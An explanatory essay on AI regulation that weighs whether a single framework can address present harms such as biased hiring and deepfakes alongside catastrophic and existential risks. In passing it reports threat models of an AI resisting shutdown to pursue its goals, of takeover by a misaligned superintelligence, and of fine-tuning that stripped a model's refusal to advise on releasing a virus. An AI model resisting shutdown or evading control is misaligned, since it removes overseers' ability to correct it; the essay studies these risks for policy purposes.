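# Can one regulatory framework cover both present AI harms and catastrophic AI risks?

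## What would one framework for all AI risks be?

AI regulation consists of the laws, official guidance and public bodies that governments use to try to limit the harm AI can do. A hiring program may reject qualified applicants because of their sex. Whole professions may shrink over a decade. Some researchers also think that future AI systems could escape human control. Whether one regulatory framework can deal with all of these risks depends on how people classify them and what they mean by "framework", and people are imprecise about both.

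### Three kinds of risk

A present harm is damage from AI systems already in use. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026), a study of AI policy in Africa, gives the example of Kenya's 2022 elections, when altered audio clips and social media bots helped amplify ethnic tensions. A harm like this leaves evidence, such as the clips and the bot accounts, and in principle there is somebody to hold responsible.

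A cumulative effect is a change that builds up over years rather than through a single event. Iluobe and Selvan point to African countries' growing dependence on technology that others design and control, which they describe as "building up now". Each contract with a foreign supplier may be sensible in itself, and nobody has an obvious complaint to file.

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large damage that is hard to reverse. It is called an existential risk if it threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Catastrophic risks include misuse, such as an attacker using AI to cause mass casualties, and loss of control. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) bases the argument for loss of control on two premises. The first is that people can build, in the not-too-distant future, a machine far better than any human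 at the kinds of thinking needed to take power. The second is that unless its makers take great care over its goals, such a machine may end up with goals they did not intend. Almost any goal would then give the machine a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal while off. Häggström grants that the second premise is unproven but argues that the support for it is too strong to ignore.

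The three kinds are connected. Iluobe and Selvan note that widespread disinformation, a present harm, can weaken democratic oversight and so make a dangerous concentration of power more likely later.

### Why time is a poor way to sort them

Much of the literature calls these risks "near-term", "medium-term" and "long-term". The words suggest a calendar, but writers put several other things into them. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions and found that even a single author could switch criteria halfway. One of their examples, Brundage, had defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions on which research priorities differ:

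- Capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on possible effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to focus on issues that are relatively certain and well understood or on more uncertain and speculative ones.
- Extremity: whether to focus on impacts at all scales or to give priority to those that may be particularly large.

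All four are matters of degree. They are also correlated, because working on the largest impacts usually means accepting more speculation. Only capabilities and impacts concern time. Certainty and extremity describe the nature of an impact, and Prunkl and Whittlestone treat them as reasons people have for choosing one problem over another.

The examples above fall on the four dimensions roughly as follows (the placing is a matter of judgement, especially in the last two columns):

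| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered audio in Kenya's elections | Current systems | Immediate | Fairly well understood | Serious, mostly within one country |
| Dependence on foreign AI technology | Mostly current systems | Years to decades | Direction fairly clear, size unclear | Large but gradual |
| Loss of control | Much more advanced systems | Disputed | Speculative | Extreme |

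A simple split into near-term and long-term leaves out the middle row, which covers technology that exists today and has consequences that may last for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting this combination, and they asked whether injustices that current algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. A regulator who files every problem with today's systems under "near-term" would also miss these lasting consequences.

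A dispute about dates can also hide a disagreement about something else. Prunkl and Whittlestone describe an exchange over the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI could threaten human existence. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered with survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell then pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about whether work on the problem today was important and likely to make progress.

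Häggström objects for a different reason, which is that many forecasters now expect transformative AI sooner. In 2020 the most respected forecast, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median about three decades away. By 2024, he reports, estimates were often in single-digit years. Those estimates put the decisive period before 2034, so loss of control is an example of a catastrophic risk that may be close. Häggström thinks calling such an event "long-term" invites confusion, and he proposes dropping the term.

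Häggström's point about terminology holds even if the short forecasts turn out wrong, and there is some reason to doubt them. He acknowledges that his own work is mostly on the side of the field that worries about catastrophe, and he observes that timelines get shorter closer to Silicon Valley, which might reflect better information or local enthusiasm. But a government that had classified loss of control as "long-term" in 2020 would have had reason to reclassify it four years later, although the damage it was trying to prevent was just as severe. Severity and reversibility are more stable categories than dates, so catastrophic risk is best defined by them.

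### How "AI ethics" and "AI safety" came apart

The time labels have lasted partly because they match two research communities. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace both to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to put AI systems to practical use. AI safety grew out of the writing of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on existential risk, and at first it concentrated on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. AI ethics came from older research on how algorithms affect society, gained momentum as real systems did visible damage, and focused on principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. The communities were already hostile to each other by 2020, when Prunkl and Whittlestone described one camp that called distant dangers overblown and another in which some thought those dangers dwarfed everything else.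 Two open letters in 2023 made the hostility much worse. On 28 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Three days later the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) objected that the letter steered debate towards "hypothetical risks" and addressed none of the harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher whose work the letter had cited, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The second letter, published on 30 May, was a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including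 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Häggström records that the two letters were followed by a surge of complaints that talk of catastrophe was distracting people from present harms.

The two communities mostly ignore each other, and open disputes are rarer in the research literature than this history suggests. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model grade about 3,500 papers on how far each dealt with the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged and only 32 as attempts to discredit the other side.

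The two fields are less separate than the headline figures suggest. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by keywords, and among those with at least two papers, 51% had used the vocabulary of both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also say that the divide increasingly shapes which risks governments put first. That seems plausible, but their data come from research papers, which cannot show what governments did.

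### What a regulatory framework consists of

Scholars of regulation call the whole apparatus that deals with a given risk a "risk regulation regime". The term comes from Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, who wrote *The Government of Risk* (2001). According to a 2001 summary in *Risk&Regulation*, the magazine of their Centre for Analysis of Risk and Regulation, any workable system of control has to set a standard, gather information on whether people are meeting it, and change behaviour when they are not. In an earlier article, *Where risk society meets the regulatory state* (1999), Hood, Rothstein and colleagues used the terms "director", "detector" and "effector" for these three tasks. For hiring software, the standard might be a ban on discrimination by sex, the information might come from audits and complaints, and fines might change behaviour.

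Regimes often lack one of these parts, or have parts that work against each other. England and Wales had strict European limits on pesticide residues in drinking water in law for years before the government enforced them, so the standard existed without the change in behaviour. The water industry had not yet been privatised, and enforcement would have been expensive. The regime for dangerous dogs lacked good information from the start, because the government legislated on little more than newspaper headlines. After a short spell of enforcing the new Act, police constables gradually returned to the old custom of allowing every dog one free bite.

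The book compared nine British regimes, listed in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019). Radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer, had two of them, one for homes and one for workplaces. Hood and his co-authors found no uniform approach across the nine cases.

A regime also includes more than regulators. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, count voluntary bodies and companies as part of it, since the law often requires companies to run the first line of controls while officials oversee them. In AI, the regime would include the tests that a developer (the organisation that builds a model) runs before release and the checks that a deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use) carries out.

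### Three meanings of "one framework"

Any country that acts on AI risks has at least one regime, however patchy. People who call for "one framework" want to unify some part of it, and three parts are the main candidates.

One framework can mean a single statute that contains the duties for present harms, cumulative effects and catastrophic risks. The best-known attempt is the European Union's AI Act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) summarises the Act as sorting duties by whether a system is "high-risk", a general-purpose model (one able to do many different tasks), or a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk.

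One framework can mean a single public regulator that oversees all three kinds of risk, however many statutes it applies.

Or it can mean one method of risk assessment, so that officials estimate the likelihood and severity of every risk the same way and can compare the results. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) distinguishes risk assessment, which means using the best scientific data to estimate how large a risk is, from risk management, which means deciding what to do about it, for instance by weighing costs against benefits or by fixing a level of risk that society will accept. Two agencies could share a method of assessment and still respond to the same estimate in opposite ways.

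Researchers who compare countries also separate regulatory mechanisms, governance bodies and risk management. The coding scheme in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance in the European Union and elsewhere, has a separate heading for each.

A country can have any of the three without the other two, as examples mostly from older fields of regulation show. Britain's Sex Offenders Act of 1997 was a single law with no single regulator. It required the police to record the names and addresses of people who had committed sexual offences against children, but Hood and Rothstein found that the police, the probation service and other public agencies managed the risk together. Sharing the work improved the flow of information between them, but it also meant that no single agency would take all the blame if something went wrong. AI regulators would also face this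 problem if they divided responsibility.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency regulates both air and water pollution, but under different laws and by different methods. It sets national air-quality standards under the Clean Air Act on health grounds, without weighing the cost. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires it to analyse costs and benefits when it sets limits on contaminants in drinking water.

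Finally, organizations can use a common method without sharing a law or a regulator. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards but cannot enforce them on AI companies, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. Any agency or company can follow it, whichever laws apply to it.

A country could unify some parts of its AI regulation and keep others separate, so the phrase "one framework" is ambiguous. For example, it could pass one law on hiring software and another on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), give both to the same agency, and tell that agency to rank all its risks on one scale. Both supporters of a single framework and people who want separate rules could claim that arrangement as theirs.

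## Does attention to catastrophe crowd out present harms?

A single regulator for all AI risks would have to divide its staff and budget among them, and legislators writing a single statute would have to divide their time. Many critics think present harms would lose out, and already do, because talk of catastrophe draws attention, money and law away from people whom AI is hurting now. This is usually called the distraction argument. It mostly concerns a single regulator or statute, though one version concerns a shared method of assessing risk.

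### How the argument works

The argument has roughly four steps:

1. Officials, journalists and funders have limited attention and money.
2. Catastrophe makes a better story than a biased hiring program, so it gets more attention than the evidence for it justifies.
3. That attention comes at the expense of present AI harms, and not of something unrelated to AI.
4. People whom AI is harming now therefore get less protection than they otherwise would.

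Blake Richards and three co-authors, writing in Noema in 2023, explained why public debate might tend to settle on one subject. Institutions, like people, have finite attention, and people take cues from each other about what to attend to. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is easy to discuss because thought experiments supply "very vivid pictures", which does not mean it is the greatest risk.

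The best-known statement of the argument is a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, published under a headline calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the editorial's complaints: that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other in developing AI, and that it lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of regulation.

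In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna list harms they think regulators are missing, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. As an example of misdirected policy, they cite the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless. The 2023 DAIR statement, which Bender co-wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, also objects to describing AI systems as powerful minds, because this shifts responsibility from the companies, which regulators can fine, to the software, which they can't.

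The argument also depends on the claim that catastrophe is speculative. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) strongly defends this claim, saying that none of the preconditions for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, had appeared. But it acknowledges that data up to 2025 cannot rule out later acceleration, which is a large concession in a field that changes this fast.

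### Can a method of assessment do the crowding out?

Two European organisations object more to how some people calculate the importance of catastrophe than to the subject itself. They criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions made today.

*The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress* (2024), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, concentrates on discounting. Policymakers normally give a loss less weight the later it occurs. At a discount rate of 3%, they divide it by 1.03 for each year until it occurs, so a loss of €1 billion a century from now counts as about €52 million today. CEPS says that longtermists in effect set the rate at zero. Because future people may vastly outnumber those alive now, their survival then outweighs everything else, and policymakers can no longer balance it against education,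 jobs or healthy ecosystems.

This is a reasonable objection to a zero rate, but it holds only for distant catastrophes. As Häggström noted, some forecasters put the decisive period within a decade. At the same 3%, a €1 billion loss ten years away still counts as about €744 million. CEPS also wants the discount to reflect the chance that the loss never happens, and the real disagreement is over that chance.

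AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, says it takes current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously. However, its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects to multiplying small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. A policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point then counts as saving ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, and so outranks any law against discrimination. Loi and colleagues add that the probabilities come from polling experts about something without precedent, and that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity. They accept that work on present and long-term risks could in theory inform each other, but they think this fails when one side's method always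 overrides the other's concerns.

The crowding-out concern is justified for a regulator that ranks risks by expected value across all future generations, but by CEPS's own account, ordinary policymaking does not work that way. The case for precautions also doesn't depend on counting future generations. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so a regulator that believed the 1% estimate could put catastrophe first on that basis alone.

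### Do companies gain from talk of catastrophe?

Separately, some critics argue that AI companies stress catastrophe for commercial reasons, such as avoiding regulation. An essay in Undark points out that fixing errors, bias and environmental damage takes staff and money, which shareholders dislike, while a hypothetical threat costs a company much less. Loi and colleagues argue that extinction risk is also harmless to investors, because either AI stays under control and the profits continue, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "safety" comes to mean only preventing catastrophe, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

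Another version of the argument is that companies want regulation, provided it hurts their rivals. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* describes a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for the US government to license those it trusts to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, then head of the rival company Stability AI, called licences "a kinda moat", meaning that they would protect the market leaders from small and open-source competitors. A company could want both few duties over present harms and a licence that is hard to get, but evidence that it wants one is not evidence that it wants the other.

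Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the charge. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.) They note that tobacco and energy executives typically played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening policymakers is a risky way to avoid regulation. Many academics and politicians with no share in the profits also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The paper cites a complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to risks. The complaint is weak evidence, because a company can advertise a general danger and still hide specific faults in its own products.

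Companies can also have a commercial interest in making the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions, and Meta had a business to protect. A company's motives are a good reason to distrust its draft of a law, but a legislator can learn very little from them about whether the danger is real.

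### What happens to public concern?

The best direct test so far is a set of three survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through the online platform Prolific between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

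They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, on either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

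The table shows the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted P-value measures how easily chance alone could produce such a result, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
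| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one result suggests that they distracted people from present harms. In Study 2, the perceived impact of immediate risks fell by 0.42, but this drop narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. Participants in Study 3 rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

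So brief exposure to catastrophic headlines probably doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses. But the main outcomes were separate ratings, so participants could express concern about one risk without giving up concern about another. A legislature with only a week to spend on AI does have to choose between them. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

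It is also unclear whether catastrophe holds the public's attention in the first place. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that campaigns about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation. Several work for advocacy organisations that want to mobilise people, so they have a stake in which messages work, but probably also a reason to get the answer right.

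### What happened to news, money and law?

News coverage is closer to what the critics had in mind. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used a language model to extract 47,731 negative impacts and sorted them into six categories. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks. In a companion study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), they combined socioeconomic and environmental risks into one category, which received the most coverage.

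Existential risk did not dominate the news in those years. In the larger study, it did get more coverage than environmental damage, one of the present harms that critics say the press neglects. But a ranking can't show whether one subject displaced another. Both samples also leave out most paywalled articles, which may be the ones that officials read.

On money and public interest, Swoboda and colleagues rely on a comparison Grunewald made in late 2023, after existential risk became a mainstream topic that spring. Grunewald looked at policies, Google searches, the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates and grants to organisations that work on present harms, and considered parallels with environmentalism. The advocates' followings grew faster during and after that spring. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. In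 a statistical model of the search data, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most related topics. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, searches for copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3.

This is weak evidence, as Grunewald acknowledged. The model assumes that no hidden factor drives both kinds of search, and funders can take longer than a few months to change their priorities. The grants also don't show what DAIR would have received without the talk of extinction. The same problem affects the figure that Loi and colleagues use on the other side, $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research. It shows that this research is well funded, but the money might not have gone to anti-discrimination work otherwise.

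The legislative record up to 2024 mostly counts against the distraction argument. Swoboda and colleagues point to President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, which dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job displacement. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Even CEPS wrote that alarmism had not swayed EU regulators. The President of the European Commission mentioned extinction in a 2023 speech, but the idea did not make it into the AI Act. In Britain, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords said apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, although it could not rule out catastrophe.

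The UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is the best example for those who think attention to catastrophe crowds out present harms. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned topics related to existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, much as climate summits discuss warming and not local air pollution. That is plausible, but a summit also influences which experts governments hire and what they ask them to study. *What Is AI Safety?* describes how present harms could be crowded out without any change in public opinion. If an institution defines safety as the prevention of catastrophe, it will automatically give low priority to research on present harms and leave the people who know about them out of its deliberations. Such definitions can change, as they did when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security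 Institute.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, treats the matter as unsettled. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals, but says that agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention remain open questions. A proper test would compare committee time, agency staff and enforcement cases before and after a surge of interest in catastrophe. The measurements of news, searches and grants all stop before 2025, so they also can't show what legislators do after a serious incident makes loss of control seem less hypothetical.

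### Could present harms crowd out catastrophe?

The opposite worry, that present harms will crowd out catastrophic risks, deserves as much attention. An agency that sets its priorities by complaints will tend to neglect a catastrophe because, unlike present harms, it has no victims to complain, sue or vote until it happens.

In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged seals in its rockets. The seal supplier's engineers had argued for hours against the launch, and their managers first agreed but then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the agency's engineers put the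 risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude benchmark for AI. Anyone who wants to set extinction aside would then have to be extremely sure it won't happen, and he doubts that the critics have checked their confidence against that standard. He recognises that the comparison with Challenger is imperfect. The Challenger engineers had designed the part that failed, whereas AI researchers are warning about machines nobody has built yet, and leading figures in the field disagree.

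The obvious objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that a terrible enough scenario could then justify almost any precaution, even if it is very unlikely. Price answers that the probabilities in the AI debate are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction. Loi and colleagues would say that such numbers are only opinions. But a regulator who rejects the 5% for that reason would need a figure near zero to justify ignoring the risk, and has no better source for that figure.

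Newsom's veto shows how familiar harms could take priority over catastrophic risks in practice, though his reasons were mixed. He worried about burdening California's AI companies and argued that a law about the largest models would overlook dangers from smaller, specialised ones. Neither one veto nor one summit can establish a general pattern.

Price's principle covers when a government should investigate a catastrophic risk, not how much of its budget to spend on it. How much that spending would take from work on present harms depends on the measures the government chooses. Brauner and Chan argued in TIME in 2023 that independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition, could also catch AI systems that subvert human control. Money spent on such audits would serve both purposes. Other measures may serve only one. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias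 and toxic material from training data, which helps with present harms but, on some accounts of existential risk, would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

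## What can the same rules do for both kinds of risk?

Supporters of joint regulation think that many measures besides audits can address both kinds of risk, so a government could put most of its AI rules in one statute. Their four main arguments concern the causes of the risks, the stages at which governments can control AI, how small harms may add up, and the chance of political agreement. A country could accept all four arguments and still divide enforcement among several regulators.

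### Shared causes

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division between the two camps a mistake. They argued that people who worry about advanced AI should care about today's problems because the research directions, policies and collaborations chosen now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on privacy and bias could in turn use the other camp's forecasts and contingency planning.

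Those are good reasons for researchers to read each other's work, but joint rules need a stronger justification, such as evidence that the same faults in AI development produce both kinds of harm. *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Tokson, Arbel and Lin, 2024) gives two examples that suggest they do. Amazon's hiring algorithm downgraded women because it was trained on records in which men were hired more often. Another AI system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted all of it because that was the quickest method. In both cases the developers had specified something slightly different from what they wanted, and the system followed the specification. Loss of control would be the same kind of failure in a far more capable system.

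This works for malfunctions, but many AI risks have other causes. A fraudster or a terrorist can do harm with a model that works perfectly, and AI may displace workers because it does their jobs well. Risks that share a cause may also need different remedies. An employer can check a hiring tool by comparing how often it rejects men and women with similar qualifications, but nobody has an equally simple statistic for whether a future model would resist being switched off.

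Competition is a more promising shared cause. A company racing its competitors may skip tests for both bias and dangerous capabilities, and a legal duty to test removes the advantage of skipping them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, concludes that technical fixes will not be enough without rules that counter these races and make companies bear costs that now fall on the public. But companies that sell hiring software mostly don't compete with frontier model developers, so separate laws could deal with the two races.

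### Control at every stage

The same three law professors, Arbel, Tokson and Lin, make a more detailed proposal in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. They want governments to regulate AI as a technology, in addition to regulating its particular uses. "Systemic" means that the rules start with research and development, before anyone has settled what a product is for. Their shorter essay lists the stages that need oversight: design, training, deployment, and later fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour).

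Developers often don't know what their models can do. OpenAI trained ChatGPT as a language model, and people later discovered it could play chess well. A legal duty to examine every powerful model doesn't depend on a list of dangerous uses, which can't include the ones nobody has discovered.

The last stage matters because people can undo a developer's precautions. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment by researchers at MIT on a model that Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million. The model at first refused to help someone who wanted to release a deadly virus, but it gave the advice after the researchers spent about $200 on fine-tuning. A law that regulated only Meta's conduct before release would not have covered the fine-tuning.

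Oversight of this kind could also help with present harms, because a flaw in a general-purpose model can appear in every product that other companies build on it. But it would work poorly for many hiring tools. Amazon built its tool for its own use, and many other employers use small, specialised programs. A government would have to impose design-stage duties on a very large number of small developers, or exempt them and regulate the employers. Even a model that passes its developer's tests may discriminate once an employer adds its own records and instructions. Tokson and colleagues accept that many areas also need rules for particular applications.

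They also make a political argument. Legislators can amend an existing law to cover new dangers more easily than they can write a new one. Concern about catastrophe may also lead people who do not usually care about discrimination or privacy to support regulation. This second claim is the distraction argument in reverse. It is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it.

Combining the two causes could also backfire. Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill on catastrophic risks. If the legislature had put its deepfake rules in that bill, he would have had to sign or veto the whole bill, and the deepfake rules might have failed too.

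A broad statute can also make it harder to see what legislators are trying to prevent. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects as different as deepfakes and rogue AI systems. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, complain that the media call all of this "AI legislation", and they propose sorting laws by the harm each addresses. A joint statute would need to sort its own provisions this way, or its enforcers would not know which purpose took priority.

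### Could present harms add up to a catastrophe?

If present harms could themselves cause a catastrophe, there would be much less reason to separate the two. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how this might happen. She contrasts it with the usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, that an existential catastrophe would be a single abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system with the wrong goal.

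Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis. Many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. She describes the process in four stages, borrowed from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect each other:

1. Different AI systems cause local problems, such as a wave of convincing fake news or an error in automated trading.
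2. The effects spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military.
3. The problems start to feed each other. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
4. Institutions lose their ability to correct themselves and approach a threshold, beyond which a shock that they could once have absorbed brings them down.

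Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. AI-generated disinformation has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and mass surveillance has eroded trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets collapse, people who no longer believe official information start rioting, and governments are too busy at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, although no single AI system intended or controlled these events.

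The scenario is less gradual than the collapse the hypothesis describes. An attack that blacks out three continents would be a catastrophe in a healthy society too, so the thought experiment doesn't show that small harms would be enough. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble spreads quickly, but most economies recovered from it, and her hypothesis requires a permanent collapse. She says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one, and calls for simulations to test it. So far, there is little direct evidence for either route.

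*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the more modest and more defensible claim that present AI harms may make other existential risks worse, even if they would never cause a catastrophe themselves. For example, a country whose citizens believe nothing they read would probably handle a pandemic badly, whatever its cause. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their paper a first step and do not estimate how large the effect is.

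Many experts already seem to doubt that catastrophic risks belong in a separate category. The panel in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranked false information among the most important AI risks, together with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks they considered more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Examples of such an outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The financial threshold is fairly low, since Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than that, and the probabilities are opinions. Still, the result weakens the case for addressing catastrophic risk only in a law about frontier models.

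Kasirzadeh thinks that separate frameworks for social, catastrophic and existential risks leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed, which she calls the "risk fragmentation problem". A single statute doesn't automatically solve this problem. The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk, yet an article in Tech Policy Press criticises the European Commission's draft guidance on reporting incidents for assuming that each incident has one cause and happens once. Officials who followed the guidance could examine every incident correctly and still miss the cumulative effect of several AI systems interacting.

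She also proposes more than one regulator. She wants central oversight of advanced AI development, similar to the control of nuclear weapons technology, because a decisive catastrophe could happen too fast for anything else. For the accumulative route, she wants a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Her argument therefore supports a common method of assessing risk, or at least common data, more than a single regulator. She does not say how anyone would recognise the threshold before society crossed it, which is a hard practical problem.

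### Agreement without shared reasons

People can also support the same law for different reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", and Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas have applied the idea to AI policy. In the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, countries with very different philosophies agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on where rights come from. In AI, one person may want rules against automated disinformation to protect the next election, and another may want the same rules because a misinformed society would cope badly with more dangerous AI.

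Stix and Maas think this kind of agreement makes sense when people can't settle the underlying dispute soon and the practical problem is urgent. They also point to the harm public quarrels can do. In the early 2000s, a bitter dispute among nanotechnology researchers left the public with a caricature of the field, and the researchers missed a chance to get politicians interested in developing it responsibly. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a common position on policy and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those systems.

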